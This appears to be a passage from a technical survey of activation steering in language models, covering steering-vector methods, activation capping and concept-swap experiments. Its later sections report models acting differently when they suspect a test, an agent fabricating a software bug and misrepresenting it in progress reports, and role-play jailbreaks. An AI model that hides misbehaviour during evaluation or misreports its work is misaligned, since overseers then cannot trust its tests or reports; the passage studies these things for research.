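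$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ finds the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to $h$. Dot products would count any overlap twice. Let the vectors be $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot products with $(3, 4, 0)$ are 4 and 2.4, which suggests that both are present. But four units of the first vector already account for everything that the two can explain, so $c = (4, 0)$. After the swap the activation holds none of the first vector and four units of the second, which makes it $(3, 2.4, 3.2)$. The 3 stays put because it lies at right angles to both.

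*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position, the model answered "Rugby". They also injected the part of a concept that lay outside the lens directions, then clamped the relevant lens coordinates to their values from an unedited run so that later layers could not write the concept back into them.

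A swap at many layers can overshoot. Neuronpedia, which offers a public tool called *jacobian lens* for trying these edits on open models, found that this happened easily in smaller models, so it had to select fewer layers for them.

### Where the steering vector comes from

The least demanding method, which Turner and colleagues call Activation Addition (ActAdd), needs two short prompts and no training. To make text more loving, they run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt if their lengths differ. They record the activations that enter a chosen layer and subtract the second set from the first. This gives one difference vector per token position, so they also have to choose which positions in the user's prompt to add the vectors to. They multiply the vectors by a chosen strength, add them to the prompt's activations at that layer, and let the model finish its computation.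 Given "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult and the edited one with a declaration of love.

ActAdd relies on the two prompts differing in little besides the intended property, and a single pair gives no way to check this. For example, "Love" and "Hate" also differ in which words usually follow them, and the vector includes that difference too. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) reports that ActAdd does not work consistently across behaviours and is sensitive to the prompt.

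Their own method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over many pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question $p$ with two different answers at the end, $c_+$ showing the behaviour and $c_-$ its opposite. With $a_\ell$ for the activation at the answer letter in layer $\ell$, and $D$ for the set of pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\, c_+,\, c_-) \in D} \big[ a_\ell(p, c_+) - a_\ell(p, c_-) \big]$$

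One question asks Llama 2 Chat, an open chatbot, whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where A means yes and B means no. The model reads the question once ending in "A" and once ending in "B". Because the two texts are identical up to the last token, subtracting one text's activations from the other's largely cancels the topic and wording, but not the letter. The researchers found that activations always separate by letter, so the letter difference averages out across questions only if A is the answer that shows the behaviour about as often as B is. Activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers, and a vector from much earlier would probably contain little of use.

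In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the resulting vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method did not work for sycophancy, where adding the vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

CAA is a matched form of difference-in-means, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The unmatched form needs only a set of texts with the property and a set without it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, averages over all the tokens of 72 texts of each kind. If the two sets also differ in topic or length, the vector reflects those differences too. Both forms assume that the property has roughly the same direction in every context.

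A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of ready-made directions. Training one takes a lot of text but no labels, and most of the effort goes into finding the right feature afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored these predictions by combining precision and recall, with an adjustment that makes rare and common tags comparable. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features that did poorly on a separate score meant to predict their effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

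Features are filtered by their effect on output because a feature that detects baseball doesn't necessarily make a model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen give a related reason for steering with a feature's decoder direction instead of its encoder direction. The encoder direction is tuned for detection and may partly serve to cancel out other signals. The method also depends on the autoencoder having a feature for the desired property, which isn't guaranteed.

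One can also let training find the vector. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only a vector $w$ so that desired responses become more likely when $w$ is added:

$$\max_{w} \sum_{t} \log p\,(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h \leftarrow h + w)$$

Here $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is a response that contains the concept. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 such responses per concept, and the model under study writes 72 ordinary ones for contrast.

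*AxBench* also introduces a variant, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. At each token, it computes $\max(h \cdot w, 0)$ to measure how strongly the concept is present. During training, it averages the largest of these values over the text to set the strength of the edit. The method therefore assumes that the same direction both marks a concept in text and produces it.

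Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the objective. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), needs 72 instructions, each with two responses: $y^c$ with the concept and $y$ without. Training rewards the vector for widening the gap between them:

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|} \log p_{+}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_{+}(y \mid x)$$

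The subscript in $p_+$ means that the vector is added, at a strength drawn at random for each example. Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ keeps longer responses from dominating. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model assigns $y^c$ a much lower probability than $y$. An earlier preference method kept the edited model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this limits steering, because people often want outputs that the original would rarely produce, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

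RePS trains for the opposite effect in the same run. With the direction removed, the ordinary response should win. The removal is one-sided:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(h \cdot w, 0)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $w = (0, 0, 1)$, this turns $(3, 4, 2)$ into $(3, 4, 0)$ but leaves $(3, 4, -2)$ unchanged, because its component along $w$ is already negative.

Gradient-trained vectors rely on example responses that show exactly what the user wants. They are also weaker evidence about what the model represents, because training can produce any direction that makes the desired text likely, including one the model never uses on its own. This matters for a test of premise 2 but hardly matters to someone who only wants the output.

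ReFT is a family of edits that learns several directions at once. A small learned function computes target values from the activation, and ReFT sets the activation's coordinates along those directions to these values. This amounts to clamping with a target that varies with the input. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) describes ReFT as editing activations only at the tokens of the user's prompt.

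### Layer, token positions and strength

A vector can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the layer where it is added. An edit in a very early layer comes before the model has processed much of the text's meaning, and one near the end leaves few layers to act on it. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and got the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. Turner and colleagues also describe middle layers as the most effective. But when they tested a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, they found some effect at the first layer and the largest at layer 6. There, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without the edit. Perhaps a topic needs less prior processing than a disposition such as corrigibility. The best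 layer depends on the model and the property, and people find it by testing different layers.

Methods also differ in which tokens they edit. ActAdd edits a few positions in the prompt, while CAA edits every position after the prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), persona vectors act at each step of generation. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp their features on all tokens, including the marker at the start of the text.

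In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared which token positions to edit, training separate vectors for each choice. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. On Qwen2.5-32B, editing the first two and last two tokens of the prompt scored 1.16, editing the prompt and the whole reply scored 0.93, and editing the entire prompt but not the reply scored 0.88. The order was the same on two smaller Gemma models. Editing only the entire prompt brought in the concept most reliably but made the replies worse in other ways.

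Editing four tokens can be enough because later tokens draw on the keys and values stored for those four. The prompts were short, though, averaging 13 to 21 tokens, so four made up a fair share of each. When Bao and colleagues moved to prompts of about a thousand tokens, the four-token edit fell well behind the full-sequence edit on the Gemma models, though it stayed ahead on Qwen2.5-32B. They also warn that a vector built for the full sequence can't simply be reused on a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two differ.

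The size of an edit depends on the length of $v$ as well as the strength $\alpha$, so strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. Turner and colleagues typically use values below 15, Panickssery and colleagues use 1 or 2, and Jørgensen and Hansen set features to values between 100 and 575. Measuring an edit relative to the length, or norm, of the activation is more useful. The norm of $(3, 4, 0)$ is 5, so adding a vector of length 2 is an edit of 40%. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) scales its edits this way, using the average norm at the last token of the prompt.

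The proportion matters because each block rescales its input before using it. Adding five units of $v$, as much as the activation's own norm, gives $(3, 4, 5)$, which has a norm of about 7.1. If the next block scales this back to 5, it works with roughly $(2.1, 2.8, 3.5)$, in which the original content has shrunk by 29%. A strong edit therefore weakens everything else in the activation, even content at right angles to the edit.

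Most researchers choose an edit's strength by testing a range of values. In *AxBench*, the model answers ten instructions at each candidate strength. *AxBench* uses half of the answers to pick the best strength and the other half to score it. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 replies at each of 20 strengths, or 400 per feature. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because larger ones made the text worse. Some methods set a separate strength for each token.

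Bao and colleagues avoid the search by training the strength along with the direction. In their analysis, for an activation of $n$ numbers, the entries of $v$ should scale with $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the strength $\alpha$ with $\sqrt{n}$, so that their product stays at a constant size. For 2,500 numbers, this means entries of around 0.02 and a strength of around 50, each multiplied by a constant tuned once per layer. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 during training fails almost completely, with scores below 0.1 out of 2 on both Gemma models.

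### Which activations to take the vector from

In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues found that text showing a behaviour is among the worst sources of activations for building a steering vector for that behaviour. Until recently, most researchers assumed that the activations should come from such text. To get a vector for emoji-heavy answers, for example, they would average activations over answers full of emoji.

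The researchers built vectors for 20 targets, including mentions of a concept such as coffee, styles of writing, refusal, and readable nonsense. They had the model read an instruction and a question, an instruction and a question followed by a suitable answer, or the answer alone. They then took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. The remaining steps were the same in every case. The researchers turned the activations into vectors by several standard methods, searched for the best layers and strength, and added the vector only while the model was generating. A reply counted as a success if a judge model found the target in it and the text was still normal and readable.

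| Text the model read | Activation taken | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 34% | 51% | 59% | 48% |
| Instruction and question | Average | 16% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 6% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average | 23% | 53% | 52% | 43% |
| Answer only | Last token | 8% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
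| Answer only | Average | 12% | 19% | 28% | 20% |

With one exception, the best source on average is the last token before the answer, even though it contains no emoji. At this point, which Ye and colleagues call an execution boundary, the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it. The exception combines an instruction, three worked examples and an answer that breaks off just before the target. For the concept "dog", the text ends with someone saying that they feel less stressed "with my". Vectors from this source did best on all three models.

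The average over instruction, question and answer also does well, and is slightly ahead on Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that text in a given style keeps leading into more of that style, which makes many of the tokens in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer boundaries themselves. To test this, they took a direction $u$ from boundary activations and projected it out of the answer-based vectors, which lowered success on Qwen2.5-7B from 53% to 33%. The drop supports their explanation less than it seems to, because both vectors steer toward the same target, and removing one from the other should weaken steering on almost any account of where the signal comes from.

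A second test used tasks that are over once the answer appears, such as giving "small" as the antonym of "big". Activations taken just before the answer were far better at steering the model to perform the task than activations averaged over a text that already contained the answer. But the texts containing the answer had no instruction or worked examples, so the two sets of activations differed in context as well as position.

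The finding would help explain CAA, which takes its activations at the answer letter. The letter commits the model to a behaviour that it hasn't yet carried out in words, so it may also serve as a boundary. The finding also bears on the first two premises. A probe would detect the behaviour most easily in a finished answer, yet activations taken there steer poorly. The best place to read a property may well differ from the best place to find a direction that causes it.

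A boundary activation also contains much that has nothing to do with the target, such as the chat format and the last question. Ye and colleagues remove this by running the model on the ending alone, without the instruction and examples, and subtracting:

$$\tilde{s} = h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{tail}}$$

On Gemma-2-9B, averaging these differences had a success rate of 86%, compared with 60% for ordinary contrast with negative examples and 29% for using the positive examples alone.

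These percentages are probably higher than a user would get, because each is the best result over a large grid of layers and strengths. Boundary activations still did better than answer-only ones on held-out questions. But the models were all small, and Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, had reached a different conclusion about source texts for a few traits.

### Edits that act only past a threshold

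Adding a vector at a fixed strength changes the activations at every token where it is applied, including tokens in replies that were already fine. A conditional edit first takes a reading of the activations and changes them only if the reading crosses a threshold. The one-sided removal in RePS is a simple case with a threshold of zero.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a conditional edit to keep chatbots in character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 replies per role. A judge model picked out the replies that fully adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of these replies to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis, computed separately for each layer, is the model's average activation in its normal character minus the average of the role vectors, so it is another difference-in-means.

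In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when users worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. A constant push towards that end would help in the conversations where the models drift, but it would also alter the coding and writing conversations, which don't need correcting.

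Activation capping acts only when the activation has drifted. Despite the name, it sets a lower limit $\tau$ on the amount of $v$ (again taken to have length one):

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Let $v = (0, 0, 1)$ and $\tau = 1$. For the activation $(3, 4, 2)$, the amount along $v$ is 2, so $\min(2 - 1, 0) = 0$ and the edit changes nothing. For $(3, 4, 0)$, the amount is 0, so $\min(0 - 1, 0) = -1$ and the edit adds $v$ once, giving $(3, 4, 1)$ and raising the amount exactly to the limit $\tau$.

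Lu and colleagues measured how far along the axis 912,000 of the collected replies fell, then compared four percentiles of those values as possible limits. The 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving ability. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped a block of neighbouring layers at every token. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

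They tested this on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter still work with it. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new tests.

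The average reply in the model's normal character is also near the 25th percentile. The limit is therefore a typical value for an ordinary conversation, so capping presumably adjusts many replies that had not drifted.

The limit also depends on the language used to measure it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using machine translations that nobody checked by hand. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two independent English runs. When they placed the model's normal state in each language on the English axis, only English lay above the English limit. In the other 30 languages, capping would raise the average activation of an ordinary reply along that axis, most of all in the languages with the least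 text on the web.

Yoo and colleagues did not run capping in those languages, so we don't know how much the extra push would hurt. They tried plain addition in nine languages, with strengths scaled to each language's average norm. Adding the axis cut the rate of harmful help on jailbreaks from 51% to 23% at the strength they report. Using the English axis instead of the language's own made a difference of about two percentage points when they steered away from the assistant end, and less than that, mostly within the noise, when they steered towards it. For this model, the English axis carries over to other languages fairly well, but the threshold would need a separate calibration in each.

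## Changing what the model takes its input to mean

A readout shows only that information is decodable, so someone outside the model can recover it. Premise 2 also requires that the model use it. To test this, researchers read a representation, edit it, and check whether the output changes to match the edit.

Such a test can fail because the vector was poor or the layer was wrong. It can also appear to succeed when the edit has only made the model more likely to produce a particular word. For example, adding a direction for "mouse" tends to produce "mouse" in almost any text, whether or not the model had represented an animal there. The most convincing experiments therefore change one concept and look for an effect other than the appearance of the word for it.

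### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to a word also makes the model write it. They took 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and used the logit lens to list the 20 words that each feature's decoder direction favours. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," amplified the feature, and took the listed word that now ranked highest. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary:

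$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{unedited}}$$

The output score is close to 1 if the edit makes one of the listed words almost certain to come next, and close to 0 if they all stay unlikely.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the reverse was true. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model keep repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". In a sense, that edit did change what the model took its input to be, but it didn't help the model write about the topic. Amplifying a layer 22 feature for "hair",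 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

A low output score predicts poor steering, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, since later layers may use it for something other than producing the listed words. On *AxBench*, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave an average of 0.55 out of 2 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.47 at layer 31, about three times the SAE scores that *AxBench* had published. Much of that gain was present before filtering. Arad and colleagues got 0.29 and 0.39 when they reran the benchmark without the filter, so the filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature scored below 0.1. Arad and colleagues didn't test prompting themselves, but their table reprints the *AxBench*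 score for it, which is about 1.07 at both layers.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering the model towards it.

### A chatbot's assumptions about its user

An early system for reading and editing how a chatbot represents its user had already shown the same gap between detecting and producing. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to classify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used 13,900 conversations in which language models role-played users of each kind. A panel beside the chat window showed the current predictions. Users could set an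 attribute to a fixed value, which added the matching probe direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29 while the model generated its reply.

They compared two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they appended the beginning of a sentence in which the chatbot states the user's attribute, and took the activation at the last token of that text. For the control probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers.

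| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes, classification accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes, classification accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes, successful edits | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes, successful edits | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that read better steered worse on all four attributes. This fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that the best steering vectors come from the point where a model is about to act. But the differences are small. Each attribute had 30 test questions, and the control probes succeeded on only one to four more of them. An edit counted as successful if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers came from which of two opposite settings, which it would do half the time by guessing.

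Some of the effects changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant who set his status to low while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary.

In a study with 19 people, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average after six turns. Some of its errors about users still correctly showed how the model represented them, which is the kind of accuracy premise 2 requires. For example, one man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting recommendations for dresses, and the panel showed that the model represented him as a woman.

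Five participants said, without being asked, that they preferred the controls to writing prompts, and one complained about having to retype the same personal information. But Chen and colleagues compared the edits only with each other. The man with the dresses could also have typed "I'm a man", and the study didn't test whether that would have worked just as well.

### Editing a description and rebuilding the activation

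Editing with a natural language autoencoder is less restrictive than editing with a probe, because the reconstructor turns any description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the verbalizer's description $z$, rewrite the part they want to change to get $z'$, and run both through the reconstructor:

$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

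Using the difference should cancel many of the reconstructor's errors, since both reconstructions share them. The factor $\lVert h \rVert$ makes $\alpha$ the size of the edit relative to the activation.

The researchers first tried this on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting direction only at the line break, in a single layer. Once the edit was half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones.

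The edit succeeded only about half the time. One good completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and another was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither ending rhymes with "grab it", so the edit replaced the planned word without giving the model a working plan for a different couplet. The direction may also make "mouse" more likely everywhere, since the edited description contains the word many times. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not compare the edit with a changed prompt, and say that they were not trying to outperform other steering methods.

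Their other experiment is better evidence. A system prompt contained a small formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions did mention it, most clearly at the ">" token that closes the tag around the formula. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in five descriptions of that token, averaged the resulting differences into one vector, and added it only at that token. They repeated this ten times with fresh descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

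The original and edited descriptions differ only in whether even numbers earn a reward or a penalty, so the vector shouldn't favour odd numbers in themselves. For the model to produce an odd number, later layers have to combine the changed information about the reward with the user's request. A vector that just makes a particular word more likely could explain the "mouse" answer, but it can't easily explain this one.

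But the experiment doesn't show whether the edit reversed the model's belief or erased it. Without the reward formula, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, as the user asked, so an edit that erased the information about the reward would produce the same answers as one that turned the reward into a penalty. The random vector only rules out general disruption. Asking for any whole number would distinguish the two, because only a model that represents a penalty on even numbers would have a reason to favour odd ones.

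The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. They did not compare the edit with a prompt that rewrote the reward as a penalty, but they found that removing the formula from the prompt worked every time.

### Swapping an unspoken step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has a cleaner rhyming example. Given a first line that ended in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the couplet with "coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. After the researchers swapped the lens directions for "fight" and "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model writes "morning" before it reaches the rhyme, so the planned ending seems to have shaped the words leading up to it. (A general push towards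 "light" might also favour "morning", so one example doesn't settle this.)

Questions with an unstated intermediate step allow a more systematic test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer that fit the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

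Swapping "spider" for "ant" might change the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". In that case, the swap should take effect in the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept.

The researchers also checked whether one swap works for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, a swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were most common where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, especially for number words.

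A lens direction captures only part of how a model represents a concept. To capture more of it, the researchers used a difference-in-means vector that contrasts the concept with others. They split this vector into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder, then swapped each separately. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's top five words. The other test used 90 questions with an unspoken step, and the new answer had to rank first.

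| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the lens directions made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the other. So a small part of what one could decode about these concepts had most of the influence on the answer. The naming result is less surprising given that the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says. That explains the result for unspoken steps less easily, because there the model never says the concept.

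*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an attempt by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers to replicate these experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction, and swaps in multilingual prompts worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He thinks this is because the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related. He finds the original evidence convincing overall, but the control that rules out a hidden answer has so far held up only on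 Claude models.

None of these experiments included a rewritten prompt for comparison, though writing one would have been trivial for most of them. For example, a user could get the answer 6 by asking about ants.

### The same readout in tasks that do and don't depend on it

The clearest case of information that can be decoded but isn't used comes from a test on eight short passages that never name their own language. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question's tokens.

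After the swap, the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The swap didn't change the activations at the passage itself, so the model could presumably use those directly. Editing the "Spanish" that appears in the lens therefore wouldn't produce a French continuation, even though the readout was accurate.

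In other cases, as with the word "adjective" earlier, the lens shows the information only when a task calls for it. When the model was asked to continue a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke its lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect. When it was asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46 without the edit and 65 with it. Across eleven passages, the edit shifted the model's answers accordingly but didn't move its line breaks.

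These experiments change the prompt by varying the question, but they don't compare the swap with a reworded prompt. According to the researchers, the lens directions matter when a model has to report something or use it flexibly, and matter much less for routine processing. They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind of task a new one will be, which limits how far anyone can rely on an untested edit.

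To test which abilities depend on these representations, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the edit would not just block the answer. Even the strongest version of this edit barely reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, and finding answers in a given text. Its performance on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero, and its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

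The pattern broadly fits the explanation, but other explanations are possible. Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing among a few options or copying from a text, and many kinds of damage might affect these tasks less than writing a sonnet.

Another ablation has a better control, because the researchers also applied the edit to a model without the training being studied. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and ethics when someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and now had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words such as "honestly" raised it to 0.22, while the same edit left the untrained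 model at 0.25. In this test, then, the edit removed most of the training's effect without making the untrained model more dishonest. In a separate test, where the system prompt gave the model a hidden deceptive aim, the edit raised both models' deception scores and removed only part of the training's effect. The researchers did not test whether a plain instruction to be honest would have worked as well as the training.

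### Evaluation awareness

In most of these cases, changing the text would have been easy, but it is much harder when a model suspects a test. Developers look for harmful behaviour by putting models into invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a scenario as invented may behave better than it would in real use. Adding "this is not a test" probably won't help, because real users have little reason to write that, so the sentence itself suggests a test. The remaining options are to make the scenario more realistic or to edit the activations.

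Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how Anthropic dealt with this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic took the model's activations on a prompt saying that it is in a test, subtracted its activations on a prompt saying that it is talking to a real user, and removed the resulting direction during the tests. The model then no longer seemed to treat the scenarios as tests. Nanda admires the method's simplicity, but gives no figures and doesn't compare it with rewriting the scenarios.

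Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured how often the model has such suspicions without stating them. They read the NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's response in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

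On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never stated any suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rates are useful only for comparison, because examining more tokens would raise them. They can also be too low, as in the blackmail scenario, where the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, because the 50 tokens examined can easily miss a short remark in a long response.

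To edit this awareness, the team built steering vectors from a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of an activation's typical length. On all six evaluations, adding the vectors raised the measured awareness and subtracting them lowered it. This evidence is partly circular, because the NLA's measurement comes from the activations that the edit changed. Better evidence comes from three evaluations in which the model's output also mentioned suspicions of being tested. In these, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the mentions and the awareness the NLA detected.

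Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. For eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the user's messages to be more realistic but left the system prompts unchanged. For example, a chemistry exam question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. Both methods move the readout in the intended direction, but the researchers did not compare them directly, so we can't say which works better. Rewriting avoids the circularity because it doesn't edit the activations that the NLA reads.

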